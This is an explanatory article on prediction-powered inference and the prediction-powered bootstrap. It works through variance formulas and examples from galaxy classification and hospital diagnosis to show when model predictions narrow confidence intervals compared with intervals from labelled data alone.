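# When bootstrap intervals that use model predictions are narrower than intervals from labelled data alone

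## Few labels, many predictions, and intervals made by resampling

Prediction-powered inference is a set of statistical methods for studies in which researchers have measured an outcome for a few cases and have a machine-learning model's predictions of it for many. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) set out the general approach, although its simplest estimator is older and is known to survey statisticians as the difference estimator. A later variant, the prediction-powered bootstrap, or PPBoot, resamples the data repeatedly to produce a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the quantity under study. That interval is often narrower than one from the measured cases alone, which helps because measurements are usually the expensive part of a study.

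One example is estimating the share of galaxies that have spiral arms, which astronomers want to know because the arms are associated with star formation. A trustworthy answer requires people to look at the images, and volunteers have done so for 304,122 galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, as *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) describes. Statisticians like these data because they can hide most of the human labels, compute an interval from the rest, and compare it with the share in the full set. *AI-Powered Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses a version in which at most 1,000 images keep their labels, about 15,000 count as unlabelled, and the true share is about 0.26. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses a larger version with 167,434 images, 26.22% of them spiral. Angelopoulos and colleagues report 1,364,122 images, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 300,000 annotated images they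 mention just before. Whichever count is used, the unlabelled images far outnumber the labelled ones.

The images with human labels form the *labelled sample*, of size n. For each image, researchers know the features X (here, the picture) and the true outcome Y, which is 1 for a spiral and 0 otherwise. The *unlabelled sample*, of size N, has only features. With 100 labelled and 15,000 unlabelled images, N/n is 150. The *prediction* f(X), available for every image in both samples, is the model's estimated probability that the galaxy has spiral arms. The quantity to estimate is the mean of Y over the whole population of galaxies, which is the share of spirals.

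### Spread, standard error and coverage

The *variance* of a quantity is its average squared distance from its own mean. If 26% of galaxies are spirals, the variance of Y is 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is about 0.44.

The *standard error* instead measures how much an estimate varies from sample to sample. If many astronomers each drew a fresh 100 images and computed the share of spirals, the standard error would be the standard deviation of their answers. For a mean, it equals the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of the sample size, so 100 labels give 0.044 and 1,000 labels give 0.014. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns against confusing the two measures, because a large sample has a tiny standard error even when the individual values vary widely. The average of 15,000 predictions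 is therefore very stable, even if the predictions are widely scattered.

*Covariance* describes how two quantities move together. For example, suppose four galaxies have outcomes 1, 1, 0, 0 and predictions 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1. Both sets average 0.5. Multiplying each outcome's difference from 0.5 by the matching prediction's difference from 0.5 gives 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The covariance is the average of these products, 0.15. It is positive because the predictions tend to be high where the outcomes are high. *Correlation* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. For these galaxies it is about 0.95.

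A 90% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 90% of repeated samples. The share that actually contain it is the procedure's *coverage*. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that coverage is a property of a long sequence of intervals, not of any single one. If 100 simulated galaxy studies each compute a 90% interval, about 90 should contain the true value, 0.26. If only 70 do, the procedure undercovers, and that may be why its intervals look attractively narrow.

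The *classical interval* uses the labelled sample alone:

mean of Y in the labelled sample ± z × √(variance of Y / n)

*Confidence Intervals for a Single Population Mean* lists the multiplier z as about 1.645 for a 90% interval and 1.96 for a 95% one. If 26 of 100 labelled galaxies are spirals, the 90% interval for the proportion of spirals runs from 0.188 to 0.332. With 260 spirals among 1,000 labels, it runs from 0.237 to 0.283. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

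### The bootstrap

The classical formula relies on a simple expression for the standard error of a mean. The standard errors of many other statistics have no such expression. *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced a general method that replaces the formula with computation, and its first example is the variance of a sample median.

To make a bootstrap interval from a sample of n cases, we draw n cases at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others are left out. We then recompute the statistic on this *resample*. For example, the five labels 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 have a mean of 0.4. One resample might be 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.2, and the next 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, with a mean of 0.6. After a few thousand rounds, we sort the recomputed values and keep the middle 90% or 95%. The ends of that range are the *percentile interval*. *What Teachers Should Know about the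 Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) illustrates this with a student's record of television commercials. Ten half-hours of basic cable averaged 9.21 minutes of advertising, and the middle 95% of 10,000 resampled means ran from 8.38 to 9.99 minutes.

The ideal way to find a standard error would be to draw thousands of new samples from the population and measure how much the statistic varies. Because that is impractical, the bootstrap draws new samples from the original sample, using it as an estimate of the population. Statisticians call this substitution the plug-in principle. If the sample resembles the population, resampled means scatter around the sample mean in much the way that sample means scatter around the true mean.

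The bootstrap shows how much a statistic varies between samples, but not where the true value lies. As Hesterberg emphasises, the resampled values fall around the observed statistic, and taking more resamples does not move them closer to the truth. For a mean, the bootstrap spread is also too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), a shortfall of about 5% with ten cases and 0.5% with a hundred. The number of resamples matters less. For rough work 1,000 is enough, and Hesterberg recommends 10,000 or more where accuracy is important.

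The method extends to two samples. The student had also timed ten half-hours of extended cable. To get an interval for the difference between the channel types, Hesterberg resampled each group separately and subtracted the means. The difference had a standard error of 0.76 minutes, larger than the 0.42 and 0.62 for the two group means, because it combined two independent noisy averages. It is therefore a little surprising that PPBoot, which combines three averages, can have less noise than the labelled average alone.

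### PPBoot, line by line

Zrnic (2024), in *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap*, applies the two-sample recipe to labelled and unlabelled data. The user picks a statistic S, an error level α (0.1 for a 90% interval) and a number of rounds B. S can be any sensible estimator that one would apply to fully labelled data, for instance a mean, a median, a regression coefficient or a correlation. That generality was the reason for using the bootstrap, since the earlier prediction-powered methods needed a new variance derivation for each new kind of problem. The algorithm goes as follows:

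1. Draw n cases from the labelled sample with replacement. Each case brings its features, its true outcome and its prediction along together.
2. Separately, draw N cases from the unlabelled sample with replacement, each with its prediction.
3. On these resampled cases, compute S(unlabelled predictions) + S(labelled outcomes) − S(labelled predictions), and store the result.
4. Repeat the first three steps until there are B stored results.
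5. Report the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the stored results. With B = 1,000 and α = 0.1, these are roughly the 50th and the 950th values in order of size.

The expression in step 3 is the *prediction-powered estimate*. Its *correction term* is the statistic on the labelled outcomes minus the statistic on the model's predictions for the same data. For the galaxies, the estimate is the average prediction over the unlabelled images plus the average of outcome minus prediction over the labelled ones.

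Three rounds with invented numbers, for 100 labelled and 15,000 unlabelled images, might look like this:

| Round | Unlabelled predictions (mean) | Labelled outcomes (mean) | Labelled predictions (mean) | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.291 | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.259 |
| 2 | 0.289 | 0.310 | 0.318 | 0.281 |
| 3 | 0.290 | 0.220 | 0.272 | 0.238 |

The mean of the labelled outcomes varies between 0.22 and 0.31, and the stored results cover about half that range. In round 2 the draw contained many spirals. The model recognised many of them, so the labelled predictions rose too, and the subtraction removed much of the excess. This works only because step 1 draws each outcome together with its own prediction. If the computer drew them separately, a draw with many spirals would no longer come with high predictions, and nothing would offset the excess.

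The Python package for these methods, ppi-py, resamples labelled outcomes together with their predictions and resamples the unlabelled cases separately (*Source code for ppi_py.ppi*). By default, it runs 1,000 rounds and returns a 90% percentile interval. It also estimates a weight for the predictions from the data unless the user sets the parameter `lam` to 1. This can mislead newcomers, because the result is a tuned version of PPBoot instead of the basic one above.

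### What the method assumes

Zrnic assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases are all independent draws from the same population. If the volunteers had labelled only bright, nearby galaxies, the model's errors on those would not reliably indicate its errors on faint ones, and the correction term would be wrong for the population as a whole. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) express the same condition in missing-data terms. They require that outcomes be missing completely at random, meaning that whether a case has a label is unrelated to anything about the case. They also require complete features for every case, because the model cannot produce a prediction without them.

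The two samples must also be independent, which is easy to get wrong in code. The galaxy example in ppi-py's *Getting Started* draws 1,000 labelled images at random from the full set, but then takes as unlabelled every image after the first 1,000 in the file's original order, so most of the labelled images are in both samples. The overlap probably does little harm when the unlabelled sample is so much larger, but a real analysis should keep the samples separate. The example's 90% interval, from a normal-approximation formula with a tuned weight, runs from 0.232 to 0.263 and contains the true share of 0.259.

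Finally, the model must not have been trained on the labelled sample. A model usually fits the cases it was trained on better than new ones, so its errors on the labelled cases would understate its errors on other cases. For the galaxies, Angelopoulos and colleagues used predictions from an image-recognition network that they had fine-tuned on a separate set of pictures. Researchers without a ready-made model can use a variant, cross-PPBoot, which trains several models on different parts of the labelled sample and gives each labelled case a prediction from a model that was not trained on it.

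Nowhere in this list is there a requirement that the model be any good. Suppose it sees spiral arms in smudges, and its predictions average 0.30 over a population in which the true share is 0.26. The unlabelled predictions will then average about 0.30. So will the labelled predictions, since those images come from the same population. In expectation the two cancel, and what remains is the mean of the labelled outcomes:

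E[f(X)] + E[Y] − E[f(X)] = E[Y]

A model that returned 0.9 for every picture would pass this test too. For a mean, the cancellation holds at any sample size. For other statistics, Zrnic's argument relies on large samples. If S converges to the true value as data accumulate, the difference between the two prediction terms converges to zero. Under mild further conditions, the combined estimate is approximately normal around the true value, which makes the percentile interval valid. An interval that used only the unlabelled predictions would lack this protection, and with the model in this example it would narrow around 0.30.

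### The reason for expecting a narrower interval

An estimate can be right on average and still vary a great deal, so this does not explain the width of the intervals. Zrnic gives an informal reason to expect narrower ones. If the model is reasonably accurate, the statistic computed from its predictions for the labelled cases is close to the one computed from their actual outcomes. The correction term is then close to zero, and the estimate is roughly the statistic computed from the predictions for the unlabelled cases. That statistic uses N cases, and N is much larger than n, so Zrnic expects it "to have far lower variability" than the classical estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues had made the same argument for the mean.

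The informal argument predicts a much narrower interval than the galaxy data give. To reject the hypothesis that at most 20% of galaxies are spirals, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labels with their formula-based prediction-powered interval and 449 with the classical one. This corresponds to an interval about two-thirds as wide as the classical one for the same number of labels. But if the width came only from the unlabelled predictions, and these varied about as much as the outcomes do, then 189 labels and as few as 15,000 unlabelled images would give an interval about one-ninth as wide as the classical one. Most of the actual interval's width must therefore come from the correction term, which the informal argument sets to roughly zero and which is estimated from only the n labelled cases.

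## Why the variance falls: the argument step by step

The informal argument for PPBoot's narrower intervals has three premises:

1. A statistic computed from N predictions varies little between samples when N is large.
2. When the predictions are accurate, the correction term varies little too.
3. The bootstrap reproduces both variances, so its interval has the right width.

If all three premises hold, the interval should be narrower than the classical one. But "varies little" can mean very different amounts of variation. The first premise is about an average over thousands of cases, and the second is about an average over perhaps a hundred. For a mean, a short calculation gives the amount of variation in each.

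### The variance of the estimate

For a mean, the prediction-powered estimate adds two averages, one of N predictions and one of n differences between outcome and prediction. The two samples are independent, so the variances of the averages add up. Writing f for f(X), this gives:

prediction-powered variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

classical variance = Var(Y)/n

Chen, Guo and Li (2026) use the same formula in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* to plan how many labels a study needs. They attribute the first term to noise in the unlabelled predictions and the second to noise in the labelled errors. Var(Y − f) is the *residual variance*, the variance of the prediction errors.

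Both formulas divide something by n, the number of labelled cases. The unlabelled data do not turn a sample of 100 into a sample of 10,000. They let the researcher replace the variance of the outcomes with the variance of the errors, at an added cost of Var(f)/N. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how the residual variance compares with Var(Y):

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f)

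Subtracting a prediction from each outcome adds the variance of the predictions to the variance of the outcomes and removes twice the covariance between them. The errors vary less than the outcomes only if twice the covariance is larger than the variance of the predictions.

### A worked example

Suppose that 40% of a hospital's patients have some condition, and that a classifier gives each patient a prediction of 1 or 0. Its *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the condition who get a 1, is 0.9. Its *specificity*, the share of patients without the condition who get a 0, is also 0.9. Doctors have diagnosed 100 patients, and another 10,000 have only predictions. A labelled sample that exactly mirrored the population would look like this:

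| | Prediction 1 | Prediction 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 36 | 4 |
| Does not have it | 6 | 54 |

Chen and colleagues give formulas for calculating the variances from the three shares. The share of patients with a prediction of 1 is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. The variance of the outcomes is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and that of the predictions is 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.2436. Their covariance is 0.36 − 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.192. The residual variance is therefore 0.24 + 0.2436 − 2 × 0.192 = 0.0996, which is 41.5% of the variance of the outcomes.

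| Quantity | Variance | Standard error | Width of a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the unlabelled predictions | 0.2436/10,000 = 0.000024 | 0.0049 | 0.016 |
| Correction term | 0.0996/100 = 0.000996 | 0.0316 | 0.104 |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 0.001020 | 0.0319 | 0.105 |
| Classical estimate | 0.24/100 = 0.002400 | 0.0490 | 0.161 |

The interval is about 35% narrower. But the correction term accounts for about 98% of the remaining variance, so the informal argument is wrong about which term sets the width, as the galaxy data already suggested. The correction typically varies by 0.03, which is small next to a share of 0.4 but more than six times the 0.0049 from the unlabelled predictions.

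With 100 labels and 10,000 predictions, the standard error is 0.0319. A classical study would need about 235 labels to match that, which is proportionally about the same saving in labels as in the galaxy study. If the unlabelled term set the interval's width, the classical study would need nearly 10,000 labels.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, reach the same conclusion for a wider class of statistics. They treat the labelled cases as a random subset of one large pool and split the variance into two parts. The first part would remain even if every case in the pool had a label. The second comes from the prediction errors and grows as labels become scarcer. When few cases have labels, the second part is much larger than the first unless the model is highly accurate.

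The gain is easier to see if we write the estimate as the labelled mean of Y plus an adjustment, the unlabelled mean prediction minus the labelled mean prediction. Suppose the doctors draw 46 patients with the condition instead of 40. On average, the classifier will predict 1 for 0.9 × 46 + 0.1 × 54 = 46.8 of the 100 labelled patients, compared with 42% of the unlabelled ones. The excess of 4.8 percentage points is evidence that the labelled sample is unusual. Subtracting it from 0.46 gives 0.412, which reduces the error from 0.06 to 0.012.

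The adjustment thus removes about four-fifths of the luck in who ended up in the labelled sample. It also adds some luck, because the number of patients the classifier gets wrong differs from sample to sample. Of the residual variance of 0.0996, 0.0096 is left over from variation in the number of patients with the condition, and 0.09 comes from variation in the classifier's mistakes. More unlabelled patients would not reduce either part, because both arise among the 100 labelled ones.

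### Why the bootstrap must keep pairs together

The third premise requires the bootstrap to arrive at these same variances without any formula. For a mean, it does. Because PPBoot keeps each labelled patient's outcome and prediction together, the mean outcome minus the mean prediction is simply the mean of the resampled differences Y − f. The variance of a resampled mean is the variance within the sample divided by the sample size. Apart from the noise that comes from using a finite number of rounds, the variance of the stored results is therefore:

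(variance of f in the unlabelled sample)/N + (variance of Y − f in the labelled sample)/n

This is the earlier formula with sample variances in place of population variances, and the result is slightly too small, as in every bootstrap of a mean. The close match between the two formulas explains why Zrnic found essentially identical widths for PPBoot and the formula-based intervals on the galaxy data.

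However, the sample variance of the errors can be a rough estimate. In the table of 100 patients, it depends on ten mistakes. Another sample of 100 might easily contain 7 or 13 mistakes, which would change the bootstrap standard error from 0.032 to about 0.027 or 0.036. The classical standard error varies much less. It would be 0.048 if 35 patients had the condition and 0.050 if 45 did.

The same ten mistakes show why pairing matters. The difference Y − f is 1 for the 4 patients whose condition the classifier missed, −1 for the 6 false alarms, and 0 for the other 90. A correctly classified patient adds 0 to the sum of the differences however many times a resample draws them, so the correction term varies only because resamples draw the mistakes different numbers of times.

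This also explains how an estimate built from three averages can be less noisy than one average alone. The two labelled averages in PPBoot come from the same patients, unlike the two independent groups in the cable-television example. They therefore share much of their variation, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part.

Suppose a programmer overlooked this and resampled the labelled outcomes and the labelled predictions separately. The covariance would vanish from the calculation, and the variance would be:

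0.24/100 + 0.2436/100 + 0.2436/10,000 = 0.00486

The standard error would be about 0.070, more than twice the correct figure and 42% above the classical one. The estimate would still be as precise as before, but its interval would be much too wide.

If the hospital had diagnosed one group of 100 patients and computed the labelled predictions on a different group of 100, 0.070 would be the correct standard error. The estimate would still be right on average, but the doctors would do better to ignore the classifier. To get a narrower interval, the researcher therefore needs outcomes and predictions for the same cases, as well as an accurate model and a large unlabelled sample.

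### The break-even condition

The two variance formulas also show exactly when the predictions help. The prediction-powered variance is the smaller one if

Var(f)/N + [Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f)]/n < Var(Y)/n

Multiplying by n and cancelling Var(Y) leaves Var(f) × (1 + n/N) < 2 Cov(Y, f). Dividing by 2 Var(f) then gives:

Cov(Y, f)/Var(f) > (1 + n/N)/2

The left side is the *slope of Y on f*, the average change in the outcome when the prediction rises by one unit. When the prediction is either 1 or 0, the slope is the share of cases with the outcome among those predicted 1, minus the share among those predicted 0. In the hospital example, 36 of the 42 patients with a prediction of 1 have the condition, as do 4 of the 58 with a prediction of 0, so the slope is 0.857 − 0.069 = 0.788. With 100 unlabelled patients for each labelled one, the threshold is 0.505, so the classifier meets the condition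 by a wide margin.

A weaker classifier can make the interval wider than the classical one. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.7, the predictions would have a variance of 0.2484 and a covariance with the outcome of 0.096, giving a slope of 0.386. The residual variance would be 0.296, more than the outcome variance of 0.24. The standard error would rise to 0.055, making the interval about 12% wider than the classical one. Yet this classifier would be right 70% of the time, compared with 60% for predicting 0 for every patient. Its sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 0.76 for the two intervals to be equally wide.

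Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *No Free Lunch* that the unweighted estimate can have a higher variance than the classical one when the predictions do not track the outcomes well enough. This can happen even when the estimate is unbiased. The estimate from the weak classifier is right on average, and its wide interval correctly reflects its high variance. A model that gives every case the same prediction does not raise the variance, because its predictions do not vary.

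The threshold changes slightly if the researcher averages the predictions over all cases, including the labelled ones. Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues (2024) analyse this version in *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data*. For a mean, their condition reduces to a slope above 1/2, whatever the ratio N/n. Including the labelled cases is equivalent to multiplying the adjustment by N/(N + n), and this slight shrinkage offsets the noise in the unlabelled average. With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled patients, the standard error falls only from 0.0319 to 0.0318.

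Gronsbell and colleagues also extend the condition to regression coefficients and other statistics that solve an equation averaged over the cases. The extended condition replaces Y with each case's contribution to that equation computed from the outcome, and f with the contribution computed from the prediction. This result holds for large samples, whereas the result for the mean is exact at any sample size.

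### The same device in surveys

Survey statisticians worked this out for means decades ago. They often have a register of an entire population but can afford to measure the outcome only for a sample of it. Breidt and Opsomer (2017), in *Model-Assisted Survey Estimation with Modern Prediction Techniques*, mention a state's registry of recreational fishing licences, which might record whether each angler owns a boat. To estimate how many red snapper the anglers catch, a statistician could predict each licence holder's catch from the registry and add up the predictions. The statistician would then interview a random sample to find out how far off the predictions are and correct the total accordingly, which gives the difference estimator.

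Breidt and Opsomer show that the estimator is exactly unbiased however poor the prediction rule is, provided the rule does not depend on the sample. Its variance comes only from the prediction errors, because the sum of predictions over a complete registry does not vary. The survey version also allows people to have different chances of selection. It divides each sampled person's error by that person's chance of selection, a method Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. Lee and Kim show that the correction term in prediction-powered inference is the special case in which everyone has the same chance of selection.

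Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that their estimator of the mean is the difference estimator. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, argues that the later literature does not fully reflect this, and credits the estimator to a 1976 paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. Mozer also notes that surveys and prediction-powered inference differ in what they estimate. A survey usually estimates the average of one particular finite population, such as this year's licence holders, while prediction-powered inference treats the cases as draws from a larger population and estimates the average of that population.

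The variance formula depends slightly on the choice of target. If the 100 diagnosed patients were a random subset of 10,000, and the hospital cared only about those 10,000, the mean prediction would be a known number with no variance. The remaining variance would be (1 − 100/10,000) × 0.0996/100, for a standard error of 0.0314 instead of 0.0319. The correction term contributes nearly all of the variance in both cases, so, as Mozer says, the practical difference is negligible at such sample sizes.

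The estimator is old and works well, but it had to be rediscovered. Breidt and Opsomer report that survey statisticians rarely used it directly, because they seldom had a good prediction rule that did not depend on the sample. They usually fitted the rule to the survey data instead, most often by regression, and relied on large-sample theory to justify the result. Machine-learning models trained on other data now provide an independent rule in many fields. The method has since returned to surveys, its original use. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) averages predictions over a large file of people, corrects the average with a much smaller human survey, and applies survey weights to both the average and the correction.

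### The same device in simulation

People who run computer simulations call this method *control variates*. According to *Variance Reduction Methods*, a set of online course notes, Hammersley and Handscomb systematised it in a 1964 monograph. Gronsbell and colleagues describe an application by Rothery that closely resembles the hospital example, because both quantities are either 1 or 0. A statistician simulates many datasets to estimate how often a new test detects a real effect. An older test's detection rate is already known, so the statistician runs both tests on every dataset.

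Suppose the older test should detect the effect in 50% of datasets but detects it in 53% of the simulated ones. The effect is probably a little too easy to detect in the simulated datasets, so the new test's detection rate is probably too high as well. The statistician therefore lowers the new test's rate by some multiple of the 3 points. The older test corresponds to the classifier, and its known rate to the mean prediction. The method works only because the statistician runs both tests on the same datasets, just as PPBoot works only if outcomes and predictions come from the same cases.

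Prediction-powered inference differs in that the true mean of the predictions is unknown. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes the method as a control variate in which an average over the unlabelled cases replaces the known mean. This substitution produces the term Var(f)/N. If the mean were known, the break-even slope for a multiple of 1 would be 1/2, which follows from the variance formula in the textbook chapter *Variance Reduction Techniques*. Estimating the mean from N cases raises this slope to (1 + n/N)/2.

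Simulation researchers also choose the multiple, whereas basic PPBoot fixes it at 1. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) gives the general rule that an adjustment reduces the variance if the multiple lies strictly between zero and twice its best value. For the classifier with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the best value is about 0.78, so a multiple of 1 reduces the variance, as does any other positive multiple below about 1.56. For the weaker classifier, the best value is about 0.38 and the upper limit is about 0.77, so a multiple of 1 is too large. Its predictions contain useful information about who has the condition, but basic PPBoot subtracts too large a multiple of them to reduce the variance.

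## What accurate predictions must mean here

Zrnic expects narrower intervals when the predictions are "reasonably accurate", yet a classifier that was right about 70% of patients widened the interval in the hospital example. Accuracy has several common measures, and most of them do not determine the width. To compare them, suppose that the unlabelled sample is unlimited. Its mean prediction then has no variance, so all the variance comes from the correction term. For a mean, this gives:

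PPBoot width / classical width = √(Var(Y − f) / Var(Y))

If the predictions have some correlation ρ with the outcome, and b is the slope of Y on f, the ratio under the root splits into two parts:

Var(Y − f) / Var(Y) = (1 − ρ²) + ρ² × (1 − 1/b)²

The term 1 − ρ² depends only on the correlation, so rescaling the predictions cannot reduce it. The rest comes from predictions being on the wrong scale, and is zero when the slope is 1. Basic PPBoot therefore needs both a high correlation and a slope near 1.

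### Constant errors and wrong scales

This formula does not include bias. Suppose that blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg among a clinic's patients, and that a model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. The interval is then half as wide as the classical one. If every prediction rises by 5 mmHg, every difference Y − f falls by 5, so the variance of the differences stays at 100 and the interval does not change.

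The mean squared error does rise, from 100 to 125, because it equals the residual variance plus the square of the average error. If the predictions were 20 mmHg too high on average, it would be 500, compared with 400 from predicting the average blood pressure for everyone. R², a common measure of fit, is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the outcome. Here it would be −0.25, so the model would seem useless, but the interval would still be half as wide as the classical one.

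A published R² computed from prediction errors can understate how much the predictions help. Chen and colleagues recommend using the squared correlation to plan a study and show that this R² is never larger than the squared correlation. A planner who uses the R² will, if anything, ask for more labels than the study needs.

The opposite problem arises when a model's predictions equal 3Y. The correlation is 1, and anyone who knew the factor could divide by 3 to recover every outcome exactly. But Y − 3Y = −2Y, which has four times the variance of Y, so the unweighted interval is twice as wide as the classical one. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) deals with less extreme cases, in which a score is informative but does not match the scale of the outcome. The problem is usually fixed by reweighting the predictions.

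### Percentage accuracy and rare outcomes

When outcomes and predictions are both 1 or 0, only the mistakes make Y − f differ from zero, which gives:

residual variance = share of mistakes − (mean prediction − mean outcome)²

The squared term is usually small, so to narrow the interval, a classifier's error rate has to be smaller than the variance of the outcome, which is p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases with the outcome. A classifier can be wrong almost 25% of the time and still narrow the interval when p is one half, but only about 2% of the time when p is 2%.

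For example, a classifier might have a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.98 for a condition that affects 2% of patients. Among 10,000 patients, 200 have the condition. The classifier finds 100 of them, misses the other 100 and raises 196 false alarms. It classifies 97% of patients correctly. But 296 of its errors differ from zero, compared with only 200 of the outcomes, so the interval that uses its predictions is about 23% wider than the classical one.

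If the outcome affects 1% of cases, a classifier that always predicts 0 is 99% accurate. But its predictions are constant, so they leave the interval exactly as it would be with labelled data alone.

| Predictions | Share correct | Correlation | Slope of Y on f | Width relative to classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity 0.9, outcome in 40% of cases | 90% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
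| Sensitivity and specificity 0.9, outcome in 2% | 90% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 2.15 |
| Sensitivity 0.5, specificity 0.98, outcome in 2% | 97% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.23 |
| Always 0, outcome in 1% | 99% | undefined | undefined | 1.00 |
| 1 for a random 95% of cases, outcome in 95% | 90.5% | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The top two rows describe the same classifier in two populations. It performed well in the hospital example because the condition was common there. In a population where 2% of patients have the condition, it would make 1,000 mistakes per 10,000 patients, or five for every patient with the condition.

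The last row comes from a result in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024), which studies the use of one language model to judge another's answers, with a few correct marks from humans to remove the judge's bias. The paper proves that a judge can agree with the correct marks at any rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%, have no bias on average, and still provide no useful information. For example, suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, and a judge approves a random 95% of its answers. The judge gives the right average and agrees with the correct marks 90.5% of the time, but only by chance. No weight on its verdicts can narrow the interval, and a weight of 1 widens it by 41%.

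Measures that ignore how common the outcome is, such as the AUROC, can mislead in the same way. The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random case with the outcome higher than a random case without it. Chen and colleagues trained three models to detect melanoma in skin images, 1.8% of which show melanoma. The AUROC was 0.72 for a model using only information such as age and the site of the lesion, 0.79 for one using small versions of the images, and 0.83 for one using features from a large pretrained image model. Detecting a difference of one percentage point in prevalence requires 1,334 labels in a classical study. With 10,000 unlabelled images and the best weight on the predictions, the three models reduced this to 1,299, 1,310 and 1,296 respectively.

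The best model therefore reduced the number of labels needed by only about 3%, and the model with the middle AUROC reduced it the least. All three squared correlations were below 0.05. Because these estimates already used the best weight, rescaling the predictions could not have helped much. The scores ranked the images fairly well but contained little information about which ones showed a melanoma.

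### Statistics other than the mean

Accuracy means something slightly different for medians, regression coefficients and other statistics. In *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025) write the variance of the estimate as the variance of the statistic on the unlabelled predictions plus the variance of the correction term. This holds for any statistic if the labelled and unlabelled samples are independent.

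Calculating those two variances requires an *influence function*, which gives each case's approximate contribution to the error of an estimate. In a large sample, the estimate is roughly the true value plus the average contribution. For a mean, a case's contribution is its distance from the population mean. Let ψ_Y be a case's contribution when we compute the statistic from outcomes, and ψ_f its contribution when we compute the statistic from predictions. Then:

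variance ≈ Var(ψ_f)/N + Var(ψ_Y − ψ_f)/n

*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) develops the theory for every estimator with a well-behaved influence function. It uses the theory to estimate a classifier's AUROC and its true and false positive rates, which did not fit easily into earlier methods. The formula shows that predictions narrow an interval only if they reproduce each case's contribution to the statistic being estimated, so predictions that greatly narrow the interval for one statistic may not narrow it at all for another.

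Take the slope from a regression of children's height on age. A child's contribution to the slope is:

ψ_Y = (age − mean age) × (height − height on the regression line) / Var(age)

The contribution ψ_f has the same form, with predicted heights and the regression line through them. Suppose a model predicts height from age alone, using the correct straight line, and age explains 80% of the variance in height. The interval for the mean height becomes 55% narrower, but the interval for the slope does not narrow at all. Every prediction lies on the line, so ψ_f is zero for every child, and the predictions give the same slope in every sample. To narrow the interval for the slope, a model must predict which children are tall *for their age*, perhaps from their parents' heights.

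In Chen and colleagues' regression simulations, the predictions always contain the true regression line, and the gain depends entirely on how well the rest of the prediction correlates with the part of the outcome that the line does not explain. Errors also matter more for children further from the mean age, because the formula multiplies each error by the child's distance from that mean.

For a median, a case's contribution depends only on which side of the median it lies. It is +a for a case above and −a for a case below, where a = 1/(2 × density of the outcomes at their median). The density enters because a median is harder to locate when few cases lie near it. Let c be the corresponding number for the predictions, and let q be the share of cases whose outcome and prediction fall on opposite sides of their respective medians. Then:

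Var(ψ_Y − ψ_f) = (a − c)² + 4acq

The classical variance is a²/n, so the predictions should put cases on the correct side of the median and be about as densely packed around their own median as the outcomes are around theirs. A huge error does no harm if the case stays on the correct side, but a tiny error near the median can count as a full error if it moves the case to the wrong side.

Predictions usually help less with a median than with a mean. If outcomes and predictions follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9 and a slope of 1, the interval for the mean becomes 56% narrower, but the interval for the median becomes only 27% narrower. Even with such good predictions, the outcome and the prediction fall on opposite sides of their respective medians in about 14% of cases.

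### Correcting the estimate or correcting the equation

PPBoot corrects the estimated median, while the original method of Angelopoulos and colleagues corrects the equation that defines the median, which states that half of the outcomes lie at or below it. For each candidate value m, the original method takes the share of unlabelled predictions at or below m. It then adds the share of labelled outcomes at or below m and subtracts the share of predictions for the labelled data at or below m. The interval contains every m for which the corrected share is compatible with one half.

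For a mean, the two approaches give the same estimate. The equation for a mean requires the average of Y − m to be zero, and correcting it gives:

(mean unlabelled prediction − m) + mean of (Y − f) in the labelled sample = 0

Solving for m gives PPBoot's estimate. The equation for a median involves a jump from 0 to 1 at m, so the corrections are no longer interchangeable.

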